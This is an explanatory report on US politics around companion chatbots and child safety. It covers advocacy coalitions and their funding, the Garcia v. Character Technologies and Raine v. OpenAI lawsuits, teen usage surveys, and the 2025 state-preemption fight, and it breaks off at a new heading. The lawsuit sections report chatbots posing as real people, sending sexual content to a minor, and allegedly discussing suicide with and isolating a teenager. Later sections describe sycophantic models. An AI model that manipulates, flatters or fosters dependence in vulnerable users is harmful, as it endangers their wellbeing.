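# Companion chatbots, child safety and cooperation between AI risk camps

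## The AI risk camps and the groups that campaign for children

A companion chatbot is a program that acts as a friend, partner or confidant to its user. In the United States such programs became a political issue after the families of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, sued the companies whose chatbots the boys had used before they died. The bills and campaigns that followed drew in organisations with different concerns about artificial intelligence. Some campaign for children, while others work on harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and manipulation. A third group fears above all that advanced AI could cause mass harm or escape human control. Until then, this group had put most of its effort into technical research and rules for the most powerful models.

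It is unclear whether this cooperation built lasting trust or was issue-borrowing (taking up another group's cause mainly to help one's own).

### Companions and general assistants

Companion chatbots and general assistants both use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. They differ in what the company builds around the model. A companion product such as Character.AI or Replika gives the model a name and a personality and keeps up that character from one conversation to the next, and people come back for the relationship. A general assistant such as ChatGPT helps with tasks like homework, computer code or a letter to the landlord.

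A general-purpose assistant that answers warmly and remembers earlier conversations can serve as a confidant, and a teenager who opens it for schoolwork may keep using it for company. Lawmakers therefore have to choose how broadly to define a companion chatbot. A law limited to products sold as companions leaves out the assistant that a lonely user treats as one, while a law covering any chatbot able to sustain a relationship includes the most widely used assistants, and so applies to the companies with the most money to spend on lobbying. Some laws use the broader definition.

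### The organisations and their money

The Future of Life Institute, one of the catastrophic-risk groups (often called the AI safety camp), matters as much for its grants as for its own campaigns. It began in 2014, and Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. According to its *Finances* page, its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. The institute refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities equal to a human's. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million went to other charities.

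Encode is smaller and younger. By its own account, Sneha Revanur started it in July 2020, while she was in high school. Its summary of what AI could do wrong lists bioweapons, harm to children, loss of liberty and escape from human control in one sentence. The eight recent wins on its website are less evenly spread. Three are state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. One is the federal Take It Down Act against deepfake pornography, a harm that individuals already suffer, and none is a law on companion chatbots. The list is meant for fundraising and is a poor guide to how staff spend their time, but it indicates what Encode most wants supporters to see. Encode takes no money from corporations or from executives at leading AI companies. Its named funders include the Archewell and Heising-Simons foundations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute,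 which gave $250,000 for general support (*Encode*, 2025).

This side also includes the Secure AI Project, which drafts and promotes state bills on frontier models, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. Carson's group has a wider agenda, from national security to consumer harms.

The present-harm groups, often called the AI ethics camp, are older on average and come from civil liberties, law and the social sciences. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has worked on surveillance since 1994. The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded at New York University in 2017, treats AI mainly as a question of corporate power. The Tech Justice Law Project supports lawsuits against technology companies, and Tech Oversight campaigns for tighter rules on the largest ones.

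Much of the money for research on present harms comes from big general-purpose foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* reports that MacArthur, Ford, Kapor, Open Society and Rockefeller provided $3.7 million in 2021 to start a research institute for Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) describes a pledge ten foundations made in October 2025 to give $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. That money also has to cover the arts, labour, education, democracy and security.

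The child-protection groups had long fought media and technology companies before chatbots arrived. Common Sense Media, founded in 2003, is best known to parents for its age ratings of films, games and apps. Fairplay started in 2000 as a campaign against advertising to children. ParentsTogether organises parents directly. All three had already been in disputes over social media, and they brought members, contacts in legislatures and a settled view of how technology firms treat young users.

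The Center for Humane Technology fits none of these groups neatly. People from the technology industry founded it in 2018, and it first targeted social media that exploits weaknesses in human attention, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* grant record. Its funders come from both camps. The Ford Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* grant provided $500,000 between 2020 and 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Center for Humane Technology* (2023) grant provided the same amount in October 2023 for policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community", where "xrisk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* grant added $600,000 in 2025. The center therefore speaks up for bereaved families as an organisation that has an older interest in manipulative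 design and has also been paid to work within the catastrophic-risk camp.

That camp has also funded parents' and family organisations. In early 2025 the Future of Life Institute invited bids for up to $5 million in grants, mostly of $100,000 to $500,000 each, to organise particular social groups around AI. One award in its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* programme pays for "Building Parent Power for AI Safety", a project that looks into parents' concerns about children's use of AI and presses legislators and companies to act. The institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) grant of $550,000 supports work on "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" at a think tank concerned with marriage and child well-being.

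The funder of the $5 million programme asked applicants to bring out the concerns of the group they worked with, and preferred people with long experience of that group. But it also warned that it was unlikely to fund projects "dismissive of the enormous implications and risks" of uncontrollable AI. A parents' organisation could therefore take a grant and work on its members' own concerns, as long as it did not dismiss the funder's concern about uncontrollable AI.

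### The quarrel over extinction and present harms

The two AI camps had already been arguing for years. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* presents the critics' case against longtermism and effective altruism. Müller and Spielkamp wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog on automated decisions. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning, and it supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety.

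Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to a calculation of expected lives saved. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future, and that some policy lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The expected gain is ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. By this reasoning, no measure that helps only the living can compete, however urgent it is. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the one per cent is a matter of personal judgement, since nobody can observe repeated trials of an unprecedented event, and that dignity and rights can't be converted into units that a large enough number can outweigh. They add that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because it threatens no current business model, whereas a rule against emotional manipulation of users might.

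Other critics criticise the movement's social character. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a field that preferred long technical posts and closed meetings to public argument. In a survey, 17 prominent AI safety experts were asked about the community's mistakes, and their main complaints included insularity and overly theoretical argument. The article also quotes the Brookings Institution's objection that the dominant discussion of AI safety favours abstract scenarios over harms to marginalised communities.

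Advocates on the catastrophic-risk side answer that the concerns are complementary. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are the "symptoms", and that the disease is a small set of investors and executives who answer to nobody. On this view, a company that releases a companion chatbot without adequate testing is doing the same thing, at a different scale, as one that releases a dangerous frontier model without it, and remedies such as independent audits and legal liability would restrain both.

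John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, was franker about motive. Sherman, whose primary concern is extinction, told a journalist that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", which include running towards people who are worried about their kids. That is close to a definition of issue-borrowing, though Sherman said it openly.

The commentator Anton Leicht, who is within the camp, also objects. Leicht argues that a popular movement with a long list of causes will end up dropping extinction, and that measures that draw popular support, such as child safety bills, are not necessarily good policy. Leicht would rather protect the field's reputation for expertise. Critics outside the camp have the opposite fear, that catastrophic risk will draw attention away from present harms.

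Müller and Spielkamp accept that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but they think this stops being possible once one side's method ranks extinction above everything else in advance. The argument is sound against anyone who ranks that way. It has less force against people who expect a catastrophe within the lifetime of today's children, because their alarm doesn't depend on the interests of trillions of future people. The complaint about outsized resources is also weaker than it was. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research. The Humanity AI pledge is larger, though foundations have yet to spend most of it. There is still a practical worry about which concern gets dropped when a bill cannot include both. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question,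 whether talk of one danger reduces public concern about the other.

### Why children's safety appeals to both parties

Child protection fits what each American party already believes. Conservatives can defend the family and parental authority against Silicon Valley, and liberals can defend consumers against a powerful industry. Members of both parties voted for the Take It Down Act, and President Trump signed it. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Revanur described a coalition that had helped to resist preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. The coalition consisted of "family-first conservatives", mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, and performers afraid of voice cloning. Revanur said these people have "very different terminal goals".

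Polls on AI in general point the same way, though they measure unease about AI as a whole, not support for a particular chatbot law or agreement between Republicans and Democrats on its terms. An NBC News poll that Transformer reported in spring 2026 found that AI had a lower net rating among voters (positive views minus negative ones) than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. A 2025 poll by the group Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, and that existential risk ranked last among concerns in every demographic group. These results suggest why a group focused on catastrophic risk would want allies, since regulation appeals to many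 people, but mainly for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

Research on social movements helps to explain the ranking. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews studies of why some appeals persuade people and others fail. One factor is whether the appeal matches everyday experience or is "too abstract and distant". Another is the speaker's standing. The peace movement of the 1980s used former military and intelligence officials as speakers because audiences found them credible on nuclear weapons. A parent who has watched a child withdraw into conversations with a chatbot has both advantages, while a researcher with a theory about superintelligence usually has neither. Catastrophic-risk groups therefore have good reason to seek parents out, and parents have good reason to ask why these groups want their help.

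### Telling an alliance from a borrowed issue

A frame, in this research, is a simplified account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what people should do about it. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) identifies four ways in which movements bring their frames into line with those of possible supporters. Two of these bear on the chatbot campaigns. Frame bridging links two causes that are already compatible but have had no organised connection. In frame extension, a movement widens its cause to include issues that it presumes will matter to the people it wants to recruit.

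Suppose a parents' group and a catastrophic-risk group both believe that companies should test AI products before release. If they meet and back one bill requiring such tests, they have bridged their frames, and neither has had to change its mind. If the catastrophic-risk group wants only a frontier-model law and adds child safety to its leaflets because parents turn out for hearings, it has extended its frame. Bridging and extension look identical to someone watching a hearing.

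Frame extension is not dishonest in itself, and it can work. Benford and Snow discuss the hypothesis that a frame covering more problems can mobilise more groups, provided the problems are plausibly connected. But studies of the peace movement and of reformers within the Catholic Church found that extension set off internal disputes over ideological purity, efficiency and turf.

Coalition partners also do not need the same motive. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, cite the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century. Western farmers joined it because they were hostile to eastern big business, temperance women because they believed impure food led to drink, and the National Consumers' League because it saw women as protectors of the household. Their separate reasons made the coalition broader. Revanur's remark about different goals therefore does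 not by itself settle whether the groups can cooperate.

What partners do for one another is better evidence. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. Common interests and a common frame were necessary but not sufficient. Each organisation also had to expect to gain from pooling resources, and had to convince the others that it would keep its promises and help settle the inevitable quarrels. These were event coalitions, which form around a particular protest. *Housing coalition dynamics* (Lima, 2021) describes enduring coalitions, which are distinct organisations with their own staff, members and funds. Many partnerships fall between these two types, with separate groups working together on one campaign after another.

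Four questions follow from this research. They are the report's own yardstick; the sociologists did not propose them as a test.

1. Did the partners disclose their money and aims? Benford and Snow suggest that a visible gap between what a group professes and what it does weakens its appeal. The extreme case is astroturf, a campaign that looks like a citizens' movement but is run or paid for by an interest it does not disclose.

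2. Did help run both ways? Van Dyke and Amos recount how the Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main goal, indigenous autonomy, and stressed environmental damage to win the support of Greenpeace and other wealthy organisations. They gained powerful friends, on the friends' terms. If parents testify for frontier-model bills, one should look for catastrophic-risk groups putting staff and money into chatbot bills.

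3. Did a partner bear a cost for the other's aim? Promises are cheap, and a commitment becomes credible when keeping it hurts. A group might turn down a deal that served its own goal, or spend scarce political credit on a clause that only its partner wanted.

4. Did joint work outlast the campaign? An American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many members had seen Republican leadership as the problem. By contrast, a network of trade unions and environmentalists in Wisconsin lasted ten years, and its members came to act on issues on which they had never before taken a stand.

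The third question separates the two possibilities best, because a group that is merely borrowing an issue has no reason to give up something it wants for a cause it does not share. Such a group can still publish its accounts and trade favours, and partners with a common enemy can work together for years without much trust. The fourth question will take time to answer, since many of the campaigns are recent, and a "no" would not prove bad faith. Groups that unite to block one bill and then part ways may have done exactly what they agreed to do.

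## The lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the makers of the companion app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. It was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The lawyers used much the same legal argument in both cases, although ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a companion app.

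### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives Garcia's account of what followed. Sewell talked mainly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months Sewell was spending more time alone and had left the school basketball team. Sewell wrote in a journal about being in love with one of the characters and being unable to go a day without her. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but did not know about the app and suspected social media. Sewell's parents took away the phone in February 2024. Five days later Sewell died, soon after a last exchange with the character.

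Part of the case concerns events at Google before the app existed. The Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA and in 2021 wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November to found Character Technologies, which launched its chatbot about a year later. Garcia alleges that they left to get round Google's safety rules. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model and took both founders back to Google.

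Garcia's lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that sues social media companies, and the Tech Justice Law Project. Their original complaint (Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, 2024) included several claims, three of which recur in the later suits. The first is strict product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took care in making it. The second is failure to warn, which means that the company should have told users or parents about a danger. The third is negligence, which means that the company did not take reasonable care to prevent harm it could have foreseen.

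The alleged defects were mostly design choices. The app did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. Its characters stuttered, said "uhm", displayed the dots that signal typing and often insisted they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. They argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. They also argued that Character.AI is a service, so product liability does not apply, and that they owed Sewell no legal duty. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The developers' lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report carried by the Free Speech Center.

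Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. Garcia later presented the order to the Senate in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). Courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products, but Conway held that the app was a product for the product liability claims insofar as they arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks and human mannerisms, rather than from ideas expressed in it.

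Conway's ruling on speech was narrower than many reports made it sound. She was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", and she left the question open for later in the case. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But the company had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech. Conway also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes any expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to such a model.

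Google also remained a defendant. Garcia had alleged that Google supplied technology for the model and computing services the product could not exist without, and that it had learned of the dangers from internal research. Conway ruled that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer and for aiding the company's wrongdoing. The founders, who disputed the court's jurisdiction over them, could renew that objection after 90 days of evidence-gathering.

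Goldman, a law professor, notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway let the negligence claim proceed because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the danger. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

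Goldman thinks the ruling is badly wrong. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only open question is who is speaking. He also rejects the distinction between design and content, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design is itself a form of expression. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, likewise complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge analyzed the constitutional question only cursorily.

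The objection to Conway's line is strong for some alleged defects and weak for others. A court can decide whether an app should check ages without reading any conversations. Sexual messages to a child are plainly content. A tendency to agree with whatever the user says is harder to classify, because engineers produce it through training but it appears only in the chatbot's words. That tendency is central to the later cases against OpenAI.

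Garcia's lawyers somewhat overstated their win. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they said the judge had reached the core issue of whether the language model itself was a defective product. Conway had ruled on the app and, in Google's case, on the model as a component of it. She had not decided that the model was defective, and a judge at that stage must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

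### Settlement, restrictions and bankruptcy

No jury tested those allegations. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the two companies had agreed "in principle" to settle multiple suits over harm to teenagers, including Garcia's. A settlement spares a family years of litigation, but it also means no appeal court reviews the ruling on speech, and judges elsewhere can follow Conway's order or ignore it.

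Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots and would build them a separate version. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the decision, though some people doubted that the planned age checks would work.

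Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) identifies this as the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm. Coleman argued that the company had removed one feature but left others. Minors could still use Stories, for example, in which they chose a scenario and chatbots acted it out, sometimes with explicit or romantic content.

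Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company planned to keep operating while it looked for a buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character Technologies' debts at more than $50 million.

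The lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Running a chatbot for millions of people who mostly pay nothing is expensive even without lawsuits. A Chapter 11 filing normally pauses private suits against a company, so families who had not yet been paid would have to wait alongside its other creditors.

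### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that in the months between, it became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and discussed suicide with him at length. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their accusation that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". They say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened and that ChatGPT never ended a conversation.

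The Raines brought the same three core claims as Garcia, along with claims for wrongful death and unfair business practices. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, their strict liability claim is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The features they blame include its memory for personal details, its human-sounding empathy and its readiness to agree.

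The Raines also allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to May 2024 to get ahead of Google, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. In October 2025 they amended their complaint, alleging that OpenAI had loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm before Adam's death, which would make the fault deliberate.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Its terms of use barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk long before he used it. The two accounts are compatible on many of the facts, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred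 times and still say things in the same conversations that no counsellor would.

By then OpenAI faced seven more suits, which the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project had filed on 6 November 2025, one of them with a third firm. According to their petition to have one judge manage all eight cases, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026), five concerned deaths and the others concerned people who said that ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological harm. The public campaign was about children, but only two of the people in these early cases, Adam and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, were minors.

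OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted it and paused all the suits, by then twelve, until a coordinating judge took over. The Tech Justice Law Project had investigated the Raine case and helped write and file the original complaint. It had since left the case, the law firm Edelson alone now represented the family, and the families suing OpenAI had no shared legal strategy.

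The coordinated group, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Lebanese family, who lost their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, are also the subject of KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT is a service and therefore not subject to the stricter rules for products. Conway's ruling does not bind California's courts, so the families have to win the product argument again.

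The project, now called Tech Justice Law (2026), announced Habib's suit and two others in mid-October. On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta over social media. The free-speech defence is also still in dispute. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow was arguing in October that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

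### Lawyers, parents and campaigners

Two organisations with different origins represented Garcia. The Social Media Victims Law Center began in 2021 and had spent three years suing over social media and young people's mental health, while the Tech Justice Law Project works for communities harmed by technology in general. They started investigating chatbots together in July 2024. By November 2025 they had six cases against Character.AI in federal courts, as well as the seven against OpenAI.

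The Center for Humane Technology gave technical advice in both the Garcia and Raine cases. It explained to the lawyers how training and product design could produce the behaviour they had found in the chat logs. The centre's 2023 grant from the Future of Life Institute indirectly linked the first lawsuit to the catastrophic-risk camp.

A more direct link came in January 2025, when Encode, the Tech Justice Law Project and the youth advocacy group Young People's Alliance complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, about the companion app Replika. They accused Replika's maker of using deceptive advertising to attract vulnerable people and of designing its chatbots to make users emotionally dependent. Encode was then best known for its work on frontier-model bills, but this complaint was about loneliness and marketing. It counts as help for the other camp's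 cause, though Encode gave up nothing by filing it.

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America led another complaint to the commission, about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as therapists. Common Sense Media and EPIC were among the signatories.

On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and an anonymous mother from Texas testified before a Senate subcommittee led by the Republican Josh Hawley, with Richard Durbin as the senior Democrat. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association also testified, but no catastrophic-risk group had a witness.

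Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to read her son's last words because the company claimed them as trade secrets. She asked Congress to protect state product-liability law, to ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children, and to require age assurance (checking or estimating users' ages), safety testing and plans for users in crisis. She cited research by Common Sense Media and ParentsTogether. She and other parents were also backing bills in California, where a 2026 law, Adam's Law, is named after the Raines' son.

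Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, how they make money from users' attention and how they limit use by children. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law, though the inquiry could produce evidence for later cases.

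Most of the other organisations had no part in the litigation. The Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Secure AI Project, Fairplay, Tech Oversight and AI Now were not counsel in either case. At this stage the cooperation was mainly between bereaved parents, trial lawyers and critics of present-day technology.

### How many teenagers use companions

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey that Common Sense Media published in July 2025, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Campaigners quote this figure more often than any other. The research organisation NORC questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that April and May. Of these, 52% used a companion at least a few times a month. About a third of respondents had used one for social interaction or relationships, and about a third of users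 had chosen to discuss something serious with a companion instead of a person.

The 72% includes teenagers who tried a chatbot once out of curiosity. It also depends on what respondents took "companion" to mean. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters that users can have personal conversations with, but a teenager who chats to ChatGPT in the evening might well have said yes.

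That autumn, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages about named products. It found that 64% used chatbots, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI, and that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The two surveys measure different things, but together they suggest that occasional companionship is common, that a minority of teenagers use dedicated companion apps, and that general assistants matter most because so many more teenagers use them.

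### What the evidence shows about causation

The chat logs in these cases record in unusual detail what a program wrote and when, but they can't show what would have happened without it. Sewell had a diagnosis of anxiety, and OpenAI says Adam was already at risk. Neither point clears the companies, since the law does not require a product to be the only cause of a death, but a jury can consider both. In their petition in the OpenAI cases, the lawyers go further than the evidence when they state flatly that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which the plaintiffs have to prove.

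Researchers have learned more about chatbots' behaviour than about its effects. ParentsTogether and the Heat Initiative, another child-safety group, had adults pose as children on Character.AI for 50 hours and logged 669 interactions that they judged harmful, about one every five minutes. This is good evidence that the safeguards often failed, but it does not measure how many children came to harm.

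In the largest early experiment on the effects of chatbot use, Fang and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse. The participants were also adults, and most were not in crisis.

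OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many people the chatbot harmed. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, Maples and colleagues found that 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts, though this was self-reported and the study had no comparison group.

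On this evidence, a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal teenager for months plausibly makes things worse, and a company does not need a controlled trial to know it should design against that. Nobody knows how many deaths chatbots have caused or prevented.

### How far the likeness to catastrophic risk holds

Product liability suited both camps because it focuses on the company's decisions before release. Present-harm groups can use it to attack manipulative design, and catastrophic-risk groups to attack a race in which companies release systems they do not understand. Garcia quoted Shazeer saying he had wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". Raine reminded the senators that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of releasing AI systems and learning from feedback while the stakes were relatively low, and asked for whom the stakes were low. Catastrophic-risk groups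 had made the same complaint about frontier models for years.

The Google part of the Garcia case comes closest to what people who worry about catastrophe expect. Employees raised concerns, the company held a model back for safety reasons, and the engineers left and released a similar one elsewhere. A developer's caution achieves little if its staff can take the work to a less cautious company. Conway's ruling on components could also apply to the companies that build frontier models. Goldman reads it as suggesting that any developer who lets others build on its model might be strictly liable for what they make. Goldman fears that developers would then stop sharing their models, though some catastrophic-risk groups might regard that as an advantage.

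Excessive agreeableness is another concern the camps share. Developers train models partly on what users like, and models learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. For researchers who study whether AI systems do what their makers intend, this is a small example of training that produces unintended behaviour.

But the families' lawyers mainly argue that deliberate design choices, such as human mannerisms and constant availability, caused the harm by keeping users talking. If so, the product worked as designed, and another six months of testing might only have confirmed that teenagers found it hard to stop using. The catastrophic-risk camp mainly fears systems that do not work as designed or that follow a malicious user's instructions, so its remedies are different. A test for dangerous biological knowledge would not have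 protected Sewell. Age checks and a ban on romantic role-play would have, but they would not make any model less useful for building a weapon.

Liability also depends on harm that someone can trace, foresee and pay for. A family can produce a chat log, and after several deaths no company can call the next one unforeseeable, but a first catastrophe has no such precedent. No developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, either. Character Technologies went into bankruptcy with debts above $50 million and a $20 million offer from Disney, after harm that was terrible but limited to individual families. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company that expects to survive the damage it does. For larger dangers, the catastrophic-risk groups wanted rules that apply before a model is released, and those had to come from legislatures.

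## The 2025 campaign against a ban on state AI laws

In 2025 state legislatures were doing most of the work on such rules, because Congress had passed hardly any law on AI. That May, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The clause threatened both companion chatbot bills and frontier-model bills, so child-protection, present-harm and catastrophic-risk groups all had a reason to oppose it. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried again in November through the annual defence bill, but failed.

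### What the ban would have blocked

Preemption usually replaces state rules with a federal one, as happened with food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. The 2025 clause offered no federal replacement, and Congress had almost never preempted state rules that way before, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The idea apparently began with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules and that the confusion would help China.

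The House version barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* quotes it. "Generally applicable" laws were exempt. A state could still prosecute fraud committed with a chatbot, because fraud is illegal regardless of the tool, but it could not enforce a law written specifically for chatbots.

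Nearly every chatbot bill is of the second kind. The office of Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed several that the ban would have stopped. A New York proposal would have required chatbot companies to provide suicide hotline information, and a Minnesota one would have kept minors from using companion platforms for recreation. Some supporters of the ban argued that general child-protection laws were enough. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group against sexual abuse and pornography, replied that "AI-specific dangers require AI-specific rules".

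Frontier-model bills also single out AI. New York's RAISE Act, which passed both houses of the state legislature that June, would have required developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety tests and risk assessments. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill of this type, California's SB 1047, in 2024. According to Obsolete, that bill did much to inspire the push for preemption.

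The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by a single vote. In the Senate a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but every provision must concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws, and any state that took the new money and broke the condition could also lose its part of an existing $42.5 billion. The Senate official who rules on such questions allowed it. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the ban for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete he was shocked. He had expected the clause to be removed on procedural grounds and had not planned to fight it so soon.

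### Who signed the letters

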